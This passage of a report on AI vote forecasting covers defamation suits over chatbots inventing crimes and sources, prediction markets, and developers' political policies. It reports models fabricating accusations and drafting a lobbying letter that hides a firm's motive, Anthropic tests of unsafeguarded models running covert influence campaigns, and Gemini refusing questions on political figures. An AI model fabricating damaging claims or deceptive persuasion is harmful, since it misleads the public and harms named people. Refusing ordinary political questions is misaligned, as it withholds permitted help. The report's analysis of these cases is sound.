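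Google argued that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged publication, since he hadn't said who received the statements. He had alleged that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and that two people had approached him about claims they got from it. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust an AI whose output, by his own account, was routinely fabricated. Adams ruled that the figure could be right, and that the court had to infer at this stage that some of those users received the statements in the lawsuit. Starbuck didn't have to name them. He also didn't have to allege that they believed what they read, because under Delaware law it is enough that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory. In Walters, by contrast, Cason counted Riehl's disbelief in OpenAI's favour.

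Google also argued that its warnings about accuracy meant no reasonable person would rely on its AI, and that they counted against actual malice. Adams put off ruling on the effect of the warnings until after the two sides have gathered evidence, because Starbuck's complaint didn't mention any and the court had no evidence of what they said, how prominent they were or who had seen them.

To show prior notice, Starbuck alleged that Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The court hasn't seen the letters. Adams ruled it possible that they identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and that those people could have acted but chose not to. If Starbuck proves all that, it would be evidence of actual malice. Google said he should have explained how it could have fixed the problem,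 but Adams found no rule requiring him to do so at this point. The opinion also mentions Starbuck's claim that the AI invented its sources, because courts have treated fabrication as a sign of actual malice.

All these rulings concern Starbuck's allegations. Adams didn't find that Google defamed Starbuck, or even that AI output can be defamatory. Google assumed for purposes of the motion that it can, and Adams expressly took no position on whether Starbuck's claims are viable. The standard was also very low. Delaware courts ask whether success is possible, rather than whether it is plausible as federal courts do, and the law professors Volokh and Bambauer describe Delaware's rules as unusually permissive.

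Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had confessed to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. The standard is so low that Adams wouldn't rule out that the AI understood its own design and was reporting it accurately. A chatbot's account of why its developer built it a certain way is very poor evidence, because the model can invent that account as easily as it can invent a criminal record. The allegation will probably look much weaker once engineers have testified.

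No later ruling in the case appears to be public as of early December 2026. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss before he lost, so Google could still win. But unlike Walters, Starbuck claims mass publication and claims that he warned Google beforehand.

### Other cases against Google

Warnings to the company are also central to a case in Illinois. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that the AI Overview summaries above Google's search results described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge let part of the case proceed in September. As a limited public figure, Keene must prove actual malice. He says he first complained in May 2025, that Google apologised privately, and that new false statements kept appearing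 until late September 2026.

Google again relied on the disclaimer in its defence. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), a legal news report, the company argued in January that ordinary users wouldn't believe AI Overviews conveyed facts. That argument is awkward for a company that puts those summaries above its search results to give people quick answers. The judge treated whether any disclaimer had appeared as a disputed fact. Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, and no court has decided whether his allegations are true.

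Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case than either man. In March 2025 it sued Google over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed, and Wolf River says none of the pages Google cited mentioned one. Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the claim, even though the chief executive told him it was false.

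The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls Wolf River's case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure, so it probably needs to prove only negligence, and because it can point to actual losses. Google moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to Minnesota's state court in January 2026 because Google had missed the deadline. Wolf River had told Google in March 2025 that it was claiming $24.7 million, which gave Google 30 days to move the case, and Google took almost three months. Nobody has ruled on the merits yet, and no later decision appears to be public.

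There are still few cases. Reason's *Large Libel Models* page lists what Eugene Volokh counted as the eighth and ninth such lawsuits in US courts. The US cases described here are all about invented or mistaken facts, mostly about crimes, and none concerns a forecast.

### An invented accusation against a senator

A model can also invent claims about a legislator when she isn't facing a vote. In October 2025 someone asked Gemma, a Google model that developers can download, whether Senator Marsha Blackburn had ever been accused of rape. Blackburn (2025) quotes the reply in a letter to Google's chief executive. Gemma generated a claim that a state trooper had accused her during her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee Senate, along with links to supposed news articles about the accusation. The campaign was in 1998, the trooper didn't exist and nobody had made any such accusation. The links led to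 error pages and unrelated articles.

This is a statement of fact about a named person, and it would damage anyone's reputation. Blackburn called it defamation, but to win a lawsuit she would still have to prove publication and actual malice. In her letter, she didn't identify who received the reply, and if only her staff saw it, a court might decide that Google hadn't published it to a third party. She also gave no evidence that anyone at Google knew about the story before she complained. Google has known about it since October 30, so a repeat would be harder to defend.

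Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. In November the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025) objected that this did little, because developers had already downloaded the model and built it into other products. A company can quickly change what its chatbot tells everyone, but it can't correct copies of a model on other people's computers. Blackburn also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main assistant, didn't invent an accusation when asked the same question. This suggests that Google could have prevented the error, although one good answer doesn't show that Gemini never makes similar errors.

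Senator Blackburn also sees the episode as part of a pattern of bias against conservatives, but the two examples in the letter, her own and one about Starbuck, are too few to establish that.

The wording of the question probably contributed to the mistake, since it named a crime and the model produced a story to match. Asking "Who is paying Petrie to block the rail bill?" risks the same kind of mistake, because the question assumes that someone is.

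### Extreme claims about parties in India

Models can also link political groups to serious crimes when pressed to. In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, pairs of sentences about politics in India and the United States. The sentences in each pair differed almost only in the party or leader they named, and the model had to choose the more plausible one. They asked each question three times, varied the order of the names and recorded refusals.

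The models associated the Communist Party of India (Marxist) with "silencing whistleblowers through torture" and the Indian National Congress with "rigging elections". In the US questions, they linked Republicans with "systemic embezzlement". They treated the late Indian prime minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee favourably more than 70% of the time, were mostly negative about the two Gandhis in the test, and were about evenly divided on Narendra Modi.

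Kumar and colleagues call such associations potentially defamatory, which is a stronger claim than their test supports. The researchers wrote the torture claim and asked the models which party it suited better. The models could only pick a party or refuse, even if they would have rated both versions as absurd. The most extreme Indian examples are also about parties, while a politician's defamation claim requires a statement that refers to that politician. The result still gives some reason to worry about a question like "Why will Congress MPs oppose the election bill?", since a model might use the same association to supply a motive, though nobody seems to have tested this.

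### Outside the United States

A politician can win a defamation case more easily in England, where there is no actual malice rule. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the claimant must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. The defendant must then prove that the statement was substantially true or establish another defence. A false claim that one volunteer read and forgot might not meet the serious harm test, but a claim of bribery that spread before an election probably would.

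The Act also has a defence of honest opinion. The statement must be an opinion and indicate what it is based on, and an honest person must have been able to hold that opinion based on facts that existed at the time. "Petrie will probably vote no, given what she told the paper last month" seems to fit well. However, the defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't hold the opinion. It isn't obvious how that applies to a company whose model produced an opinion that nobody there has considered.

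A German court was much less receptive to disclaimers than Cason was in Georgia. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in AI Overviews that linked companies to an alleged fraud scheme. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* explains that the summary combined material from several pages into an answer structured differently from any of them. The court therefore treated it as Google's own statement, unlike a list of links to other people's statements. After the companies sent Google a formal warning, a search still produced much the same text.

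Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Connor's report for the German broadcaster DW, the judges rejected this argument because the summary could be understood on its own and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* puts the maximum fine for repeating the claims at €250,000 per violation. Google said it would appeal.

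The EU's General Data Protection Regulation can apply even when nobody's reputation has suffered. It covers information about identifiable living people, including politicians, and requires organisations to keep that information accurate and to correct or erase errors. Assessments of a person count as information about them, so a forecast about a named legislator probably does too. An assistant that gives a 70% chance of a no vote hasn't recorded anything inaccurate if the legislator votes yes, but it may have done so if it states that she opposes the bill when she has never taken a position on it.

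The regulation also gives special protection to data revealing political opinions. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as when the person has "manifestly made public" the information. That exception should cover a legislator's speeches and published votes, but it is much less likely to cover a guess that she privately disagrees with her party about abortion. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case from Lithuania, that the special protection extends to sensitive information that someone could infer from other data, so a guess isn't exempt just because it is an inference.

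A vote forecast concerns what a legislator will do in public, but it may rest on an inference about what she believes. EU countries must also make exceptions to data protection law for journalism, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot's answer could qualify. A legislator who objects can complain to a data protection authority without proving actual malice or lost votes. Correcting the error may be harder, because developers can't simply find and delete false information about one person in a trained model. In practice, they often block or filter the answer instead.

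## Can vote predictions give lobbyists more influence or change the outcome?

The volunteer's group has time to make about 100 calls before the vote on the Freight Inspection Act. If it calls every senator's office once, nearly all the calls go to people who have already decided. With a forecast for each senator, a lobbyist would skip the safe votes on both sides, find out what might persuade the undecided senators (Petrie may want an exemption for small railroads), and make all 100 calls to their offices.

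Lobbyists work this way only some of the time. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research and political advice. A forecast of the final vote adds little to that work, and it comes too late for a lobbyist who wants to change a bill in committee. It is most useful shortly before a close vote.

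### How often one senator decides the outcome

In the earlier example, a bill needs 51 votes and has 48 certain supporters. Suppose now that Petrie and the other four undecided senators each have a 50% chance of voting yes and decide independently, while the remaining 47 senators are certain to vote no. Petrie's vote still decides the outcome when exactly two of the other four vote yes, which happens in six of the 16 equally likely combinations of their votes. Her chance of deciding the outcome is therefore 6/16, or 37.5%.

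A member of a safe majority almost never casts the deciding vote. If 60 senators each have a 95% chance of voting yes and the other 40 are certain to vote no, the vote of any one of the 60 decides the outcome only when exactly 50 of the other 59 vote yes, which happens about 0.2% of the time.

The effect of lobbying one senator is then

change in the bill's chance = change in the senator's chance × chance that the senator is pivotal

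*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015), a field experiment in Michigan, found that constituents' calls made state legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill. If calls had the same effect on Petrie, the Freight Inspection Act's chance of passing would rise from 50% to 54.5%. If they had that effect on all five undecided senators, its chance would be 72%. The effect on senators is probably smaller, because their offices get far more calls than state legislators do. With the safe majority, however, even making a senator who is 95% likely to vote yes certain to do so would raise the bill's chance by only about a hundredth of a point.

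An overconfident forecast makes the undecided senators look more important than they are. Suppose each of the 95 supposedly certain senators has a 5% chance of voting the other way, which is close to the average for contested votes in Congress. Petrie's vote then decides the outcome about 17% of the time, less than half as often as in the simple calculation. A "safe" supporter could also defect and sink the bill, and the volunteer would never have called that senator.

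### Whip counts, trackers and AI lobbyists

Party whips were forecasting votes long before there was software for it. A whip asks colleagues how they will vote and tries to win over the doubtful ones. Whips usually keep the count private, but it can determine what happens to a bill without a roll call. In March 2017, House Republican leaders withdrew a bill to replace much of the Affordable Care Act because they didn't have the votes to pass it.

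Outside groups have to count likely votes themselves or buy help. FiscalNote sells legislative-tracking software to corporations, trade associations, law firms and advocacy groups. In *FiscalNote Bets on Political Prediction Markets as New Frontier for Policy Intelligence*, Breen reports that its chief executive, Josh Resnik, told investors in February 2026 that the company had spent years using data and human expertise "to anticipate outcomes". The article gives no figures for how often the company is right.

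Some services publish assessments of individual measures. For example, PolicySoup's *S. Res. 708 (119th) Full Analysis* offers a "passage likelihood" analysis of a Senate resolution on prediction markets. The page lists the resolution's current stage as "Introduced", directly above a note that the Senate has agreed to it. The error is small, but a customer would want to know how a service checks its facts before trusting its probabilities.

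Other companies sell help with the lobbying itself. YesPress' *Fed10* (2026), a promotional profile, describes a start-up whose AI agents read every bill in Congress and the 50 state legislatures, flag threats to a client, draft amendments and suggest whom to call and what to say. Its founders, three former teenage lobbyists, want to do a $500-an-hour consultant's work in seconds. The profile credits Fed10 with catching a bill that would have cost one client $10 million a year. Even if true, this shows only that the software can find a relevant bill, which is much easier than predicting which legislator will change sides.

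Bloomberg Government, which puts federal lobbying spending at $5.3 billion, also markets AI tools to government-affairs staff. This is good evidence that companies expect lobbyists to pay for AI, but much weaker evidence of how lobbying firms use it. No firm appears to have published a test of whether AI vote forecasts helped it win anything.

The idea is older than these products. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) gave an OpenAI model a bill's title and summary and a company's description of its business, and asked whether the bill was relevant to the company. The model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases. Always answering "not relevant" would have been right in 70.9%, or about 20 fewer cases. The previous OpenAI model was right in 52.2%.

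The newer model stated a confidence above 90 in 433 of the 485 cases, but only 79% of those answers were right. This is hard to reconcile with Nay's description of the model as relatively well calibrated.

When the model classified a bill as relevant, it also generated a letter to the bill's sponsor on the company's behalf. One letter, for the drug company Alkermes, was about a bill that would make Medicare negotiate drug prices. It contained warm support for the negotiations and no requests that would particularly help Alkermes. Nay then added instructions to seek changes that would increase the company's profits and to present them as serving broader purposes. The next letter included a request for Medicare to take research and marketing costs into account, which was much closer to what a drug company's lobbyist would want.

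The experiment didn't predict anyone's vote, and Nay wrote that AI could not do "anywhere near the bulk of a lobbyist's job". Three and a half years later, Fed10 advertises a service that covers the same steps, plus choosing whom to call. Current models would almost certainly do better on Nay's test, but their scores would still be weak evidence of what they know about individual legislators.

A lobbyist also needs to know why a senator is undecided, and models can invent a reason. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 proposed changes to Romanian law and asked them to write the official justification for each. Another model scored their answers against the real documents. The best three averaged above 4.6 out of 5 and did well on routine proposals, such as those implementing EU directives. For politically unusual proposals,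 the models gave plausible reasons that had no basis in the official justifications. An undecided senator's reasons are likely to be unusual too. If the model's answer is that Petrie is worried about rural jobs when she is waiting for a cost estimate, all 100 calls may use the wrong argument.

Public posts can supply better information about a legislator, and they now take little work to collect. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes Caucus Pulse, a program that a staffer for the House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries built largely with Claude. In about six weeks, it went through 114,647 social media posts, mostly by House members and journalists, and tracked the factions among House Democrats. Jeffries' office said he didn't know about the program and never used its material. The report doesn't show that the program predicted any votes, but one staffer built a tool for following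 a whole caucus, which would once have taken a team.

### Who gains from cheap forecasts?

Suppose the railroad lobby already knows which five senators are undecided, because its staff talk to Senate offices every week. The rail safety group doesn't know, so it spreads its 100 calls over 100 offices, and only five reach someone undecided. A free forecast that names the right five lets the group make 20 times as many useful calls, while the railroads learn nothing new. Nay similarly argues that AI could make lobbying more affordable for nonprofits and ordinary citizens, though he adds that campaign donations arguably matter more than anything a language model writes.

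Vote predictions could instead favor large companies by helping them act on bills that nobody now has time to follow. A large company might have lobbyists in Washington and ten state capitals. If software can identify the undecided legislators on every relevant bill in all 50 states, the company can hire people to act on each forecast, while the volunteer group cares about one bill and has no one to send.

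Established interests are already far ahead in some fields. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 91 of the 100 clients with the most lobbyists on AI policy in 2025 were corporations or corporate trade groups. The figures don't measure the use of AI in lobbying, but they show who would have the staff to use a new tool on AI policy.

How much vote predictions help small groups depends largely on whether those groups mainly lack information or access. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes a study in which a political group asked congressional offices for meetings. When the request revealed that the attendees were donors, members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to make themselves available. The volunteer could learn from a forecast that Petrie is undecided and still be unable to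 get a meeting.

Reporters usually name the undecided senators on a prominent US Senate bill, so AI forecasts probably change little for either side. Forecasts could matter more in state legislatures, which get less coverage. Nay also expected AI lobbying to attract less notice there and perhaps have more effect.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could recruit a few hundred advocacy groups and companies of different sizes, give a random half of them vote forecasts for state bills, and record whom each one contacts, whether it gets a meeting and how the legislators vote. The hopeful view would look right if the forecasts helped small groups reach and persuade more undecided legislators while large ones carried on as before, and wrong if only the large ones turned the forecasts into meetings and votes. Public records are a poor substitute because federal lobbying reports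 name the chamber a lobbyist contacted but not the individual member, so they wouldn't show a shift towards undecided members.

### Can publishing a forecast change the result?

Most research on whether predictions change outcomes is about elections. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes showed some people a candidate's probability of winning and others the candidate's expected share of the vote. The probabilities made people more certain of the outcome, and many confused the two numbers. (A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.) In a game where participants had to pay to vote and earned money if their side won, they were less likely to vote when the odds heavily favored one side.

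A game with small payments is only a rough model of an election because people also vote out of duty or habit. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) tested real voters before US elections for governor. Some received a poll showing a close race, and others received a poll showing a wide margin. The polls changed how close people thought the race was but had no detectable effect on whether they voted.

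Stronger information can have a larger effect. Until a reform changed the timing, some French overseas territories voted after exit polls from the mainland had revealed the likely winner. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) estimated that knowing the exit polls lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. Those who did vote were more likely to back the expected winner, which is known as a bandwagon effect. An assistant's 70% forecast would presumably have a much smaller effect, because it is far less conclusive than an exit poll.

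These results are hard to apply to legislators because there are only 100 senators, nearly all of them vote, and many know the whip count. Publicity is more likely to affect Petrie through other people's reactions. If assistants tell everyone who asks that she is undecided, both the railroads and the safety groups will call her office. The attention may push her either way, or help her win the exemption she wanted in return for her vote. If she had already decided, the calls will waste her staff's time.

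No study appears to have tested whether publishing a forecast of a named legislator's vote changes that vote. An assistant's answer works much like a published forecast if thousands of users get the same one, even if it feels private to each of them.

A forecast that changes behaviour can still be accurate. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that, under fairly mild conditions, a forecaster can publish an election prediction that comes true even after voters react to it. Suppose that when an assistant publishes a probability *p* that Petrie votes yes, her real chance becomes 0.9 − 0.4*p*, because the railroads lobby harder when a yes looks likely. Publishing 70% lowers her real chance to 62%. The forecast that stays correct is the solution to

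*p* = 0.9 − 0.4*p*

which is about 64%. In practice, nobody knows the formula for how lobbyists will react. Some of the error in an assistant's Brier score could therefore come from people acting on its forecasts.

### Betting on votes

Prediction markets give people another reason to care about vote forecasts. Legislators such as Petrie have an advantage as traders because they know how they intend to vote before anyone else does.

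On April 30, 2026, the Senate banned its members, officers and employees from trading on prediction markets. *S. Res. 708* (U.S. Senate, 2026) changed the Senate's own rules, so the ban took effect immediately. The vote was unanimous and came a week after prosecutors charged a US special forces soldier with using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president (Jalonick, 2026, *Senate bans members and staff from betting in prediction markets*). The soldier has pleaded not guilty.

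*Prohibiting Senators from Prediction Market Participation* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes gaps in the ban. The table shows the rules as of June 2026 for people who might know how Petrie will vote. The last row is an inference from the general rule.

| Who wants to bet | What the rules say |
|---|---|
| Petrie or her staff | The Senate ban applies, whatever they know |
| Petrie's spouse | The Senate ban doesn't apply, but Petrie may not pass on nonpublic information to help someone trade |
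| A House member or aide | No general ban, but they may not trade on nonpublic information from their work |
| A lobbyist | No congressional ban; trading on confidential information is illegal if it breaches a duty to the source |

The last row is highly debatable. If one of Petrie's aides tells a lobbyist over lunch how Petrie will vote, it is far from obvious that the lobbyist owes the aide a duty not to bet on it.

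The House has moved more slowly. In June a committee voted 5–4 along party lines for a bill that would stop members of Congress, their spouses and dependent children from betting on government policies, government actions and political outcomes. According to Roll Call's *House panel advances partial prediction market ban* (2026), the fine would be $2,000 or 10% of the transaction, whichever is greater, plus any profit. Democrats on the panel wanted a total ban that also covered staff and candidates. Alfred (2026) reports in *Kalshi’s Clout in Washington Grows as New Regulatory Efforts Languish* that by September even restrictions the platforms supported had stalled. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Crow, Levin Unveil Bill Barring Officials From Prediction Markets* that two House Democrats have now proposed a ban covering the president, Congress and Supreme Court justices.

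Regulators will soon find it easier to see who is trading. A new rule from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US agency that oversees these markets, requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities. The new reporting system starts on January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). It should help catch insiders on US exchanges, though probably not on offshore ones.

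Insider trading can make a market price more accurate by adding what the insider knows, but a trader may also want to mislead people who read the price. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that people had bet $133 million on that year's congressional races by August, and that 1% of the accounts made 68% of the trades by value. Markets on a single roll-call vote are likely to be smaller. A railroad lobbyist could buy enough "no" contracts to make the Freight Inspection Act look doomed, and an assistant that quoted the price would spread that impression. Other traders could profit by correcting the price, but only if they noticed in time and had better information.

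FiscalNote has considered bringing lobbying and betting closer together. Its chief product officer, Can Babaoglu, described markets that advocacy groups would sponsor while making their case for one outcome, with traders able to donate part of their winnings to the cause. The groups might raise money and attention this way. But they would also be trying to change the outcome that the market is supposed to predict. (FiscalNote owns Roll Call, whose report on the House bill disclosed the company's plans.)

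### From predicting a vote to changing it

A forecast of Petrie's vote should be the same whether a railroad or a safety group asks for it, but a message meant to change her vote has to take a side. A list of undecided senators falls between the two, because it is a forecast that lobbyists can also use to decide whom to call.

AI models are now very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other people across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts had chosen their issues and researched them in advance. In one experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. The advantage seemed to come from supplying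 more information quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven AI models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

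In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. One openly persuasive conversation moved opinions about ten times as much.

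These experiments tested members of the public. Petrie has advisers, hears from both sides and may be hurt politically by changing her mind, so a chatbot would probably have less effect on her. But it could influence her indirectly by persuading people in her state to call her. Lobbyists with a list of pivotal senators could use chatbots this way to focus public pressure cheaply on those senators.

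Writing to a senator is also an ordinary part of democratic politics. An assistant can usefully help a constituent write a clear letter, but it could also write 5,000 letters from constituents who don't exist. Nay's second Alkermes letter was less extreme, but the prompt still included an instruction to hide the company's real reason for wanting the changes. Whether an assistant will write such letters depends partly on its maker's lobbying rules, but forecasting Petrie's vote doesn't require it to deceive her.

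## What do assistants do now, and what do their makers' rules require?

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, ban people from using its products for lobbying, political campaigning, election interference and "demobilization activities", such as discouraging people from voting. The policies don't define lobbying, and they contain no rule about forecasting how a politician will vote or who will win an election.

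OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. The Freight Inspection Act is none of these, so a message urging Senator Petrie to support it isn't campaigning, though it may be lobbying. The help page also allows advocates to use ChatGPT to write internal memos, summarise public records and draft talking points for a person to deliver. A memo on which senators are undecided, which a lobbyist would want before calling them, fits that description.

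OpenAI's rules would probably apply to requests about Petrie as follows:

| Request | Relevant rule | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| "How will Petrie vote next week?" | None | Allowed |
| "Help me write my own letter to Petrie." | Lobbying banned but undefined | Almost certainly allowed |
| "Which undecided senators should our lobbyist call?" | Lobbying banned; internal research allowed | Unclear |
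| "Write 5,000 letters to Petrie from invented constituents." | Deceit and impersonation banned | Banned |
| "Does Petrie secretly disagree with her party on abortion?" | Inferring a person's sensitive attributes banned | Possibly banned |
| "Is Petrie the type to take bribes?" | Predicting crime from personal traits alone banned | Probably banned |
| "Should I bet $500 on Petrie voting no?" | "Real money gambling" banned | Unclear whether a prediction market counts |

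The abortion question shows that OpenAI's privacy rule, read literally, could cover a good deal of ordinary political analysis, though the company presumably didn't write it with senators' votes in mind. A forecast based on Petrie's public record is easier to defend, as it is under EU data protection law.

OpenAI has objected to lobbying uses before. According to Futurism, OpenAI told the legislative-tracking company FiscalNote in 2023 that it couldn't advertise using ChatGPT for politics. FiscalNote had announced that it was bringing AI to the lobbying and advocacy industry. It then changed "political participation" in its press release to "grassroots advocacy campaigns", which doesn't seem to have made the product less political.

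The undefined ban matters more now than it did then. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said in April 2025 it would stop testing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI would instead rely on its restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations. The company's summary of its latest changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), covers model training, children, national security and other subjects, but not lobbying.

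### How OpenAI wants its models to answer

The usage policies govern users. A separate document, the Model Spec, describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on October 29, 2026, which is organised around five values: doing what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and showing care.

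Honesty and transparency apply most directly to a forecast. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes them as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An assistant that says Petrie "will" vote no based only on her party label would fall short of that. Care includes attending to the circumstances of people affected by an answer, who should include Petrie as well as the volunteer.

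An earlier change helps with loaded questions such as "Who is paying Petrie to block the rail bill?" In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

On politics in general, OpenAI says ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control, and should not conceal relevant facts to nudge anyone in a particular direction. "By default" leaves room for a user to ask for something one-sided. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the objectivity rule in the February 2025 version as user-level, which means users can override it. Allowing this makes sense for a debate speech but much less sense for a probability, because a railroad lobbyist who asks for an optimistic forecast of Petrie's vote gets a less accurate one.

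The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* came closest to addressing the defamation problem. Its list of mistakes a model might make included "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" that could then spread on social media. Its suggested remedies included avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty. Expressing uncertainty has limits, since "Petrie may have taken a bribe" is still damaging.

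This concern probably applies to the current version too. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is when someone who plans to lobby a named senator asks for the odds on her vote.

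OpenAI also conceded in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) measured how closely 16 models followed their makers' published rules, mainly by having a company's own model judge the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, both now old, averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules and 79% on OpenAI's, respectively. GPT-4.1 scored lower on some important rules, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. A judge from the same company may miss the same errors as the model it is judging, so the true scores could be lower.

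### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's usage policy once banned campaigning and lobbying broadly, but in August 2025 the company announced it would narrow the ban to uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. When Anthropic tests whether Claude follows its election rules, it treats requests for campaign content as legitimate. The rail safety group could therefore ask Claude for help with an honest lobbying campaign without guessing what "lobbying" means, but it still couldn't ask for letters from invented constituents.

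Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants the model to have, calls for equal depth and rigour in dealing with different political viewpoints. It also calls for calibrated uncertainty about claims of every kind, which is close to what a good forecast needs. Neither the constitution nor Anthropic's summary of its election rules specifically mentions forecasts about politicians.

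Anthropic tested its models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%). The models did less well in longer simulated conversations in which someone tried to use them for a covert influence campaign. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time.

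The company also tested whether its models could run such a campaign on their own. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks. Rules and training therefore make a real difference, because the models have much of the ability to produce and send those 5,000 letters.

None of these results measures factual accuracy. A model can respond "appropriately" to a question about a senator by trying to help, even if it gets her voting record wrong.

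### Google, Meta and xAI

Google used to have the most restrictive policy. Before the 2024 elections, it limited which election questions its chatbot, Gemini, would answer. The limits were still in place in March 2025, when TechCrunch tested Gemini and got the reply that it couldn't help with responses on elections and political figures. Gemini also sometimes failed to name the sitting US president. A block like that stops an assistant from giving Petrie's voting record as well as the odds on her next vote.

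The block seems to have narrowed since. In a study before the 2026 midterms, Gemini answered voters' questions and cited prediction markets when researchers asked who was winning a race, but it still declined to suggest candidates. Google's general policy for its AI products, apparently last revised in December 2024, bans misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive, so an honest forecast that turns out wrong wouldn't break it.

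Meta's licence for its Llama models bans using them to create defamatory statements, which covers the invented holiday but not the forecast. Meta has otherwise tried to make its models refuse less. It said in April 2025 that Llama 4 declined under 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3.

xAI, the developer of Grok, has published the chatbot's standing instructions since May 2025. For a few days that July they included a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line after Grok posted antisemitic messages. Instructions like these affect how Grok talks about Petrie, but they don't specify when it should give a probability. SpaceX, which now owns Grok, published no policy for the 2026 midterms, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did.

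### The federal neutrality order

The US government also has neutrality rules for the language models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only models that follow two principles.

Under the principle of truth-seeking, a model should be truthful when asked for facts or analysis, and should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the principle of ideological neutrality, a model should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer shouldn't intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

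The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must ask sellers for documents such as their acceptable use policies and summaries of how a model was built and tested. They also need a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

The order doesn't mention forecasts about politicians, and it doesn't govern what ChatGPT tells a volunteer at home. But a company that sells the same underlying model to an agency and to the public has some reason to follow the order everywhere. The order's requirement to acknowledge uncertainty favours an answer of "70%" over a flat yes.

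The neutrality principle fits forecasts less well because it concerns what developers do intentionally. If a model overestimates one party's chances because its training data covered that party better, nobody has built in a partisan judgment. An agency could still object that the forecasts are inaccurate, but it would first have to measure how much they favor one party.

### What chatbots answered before the midterms

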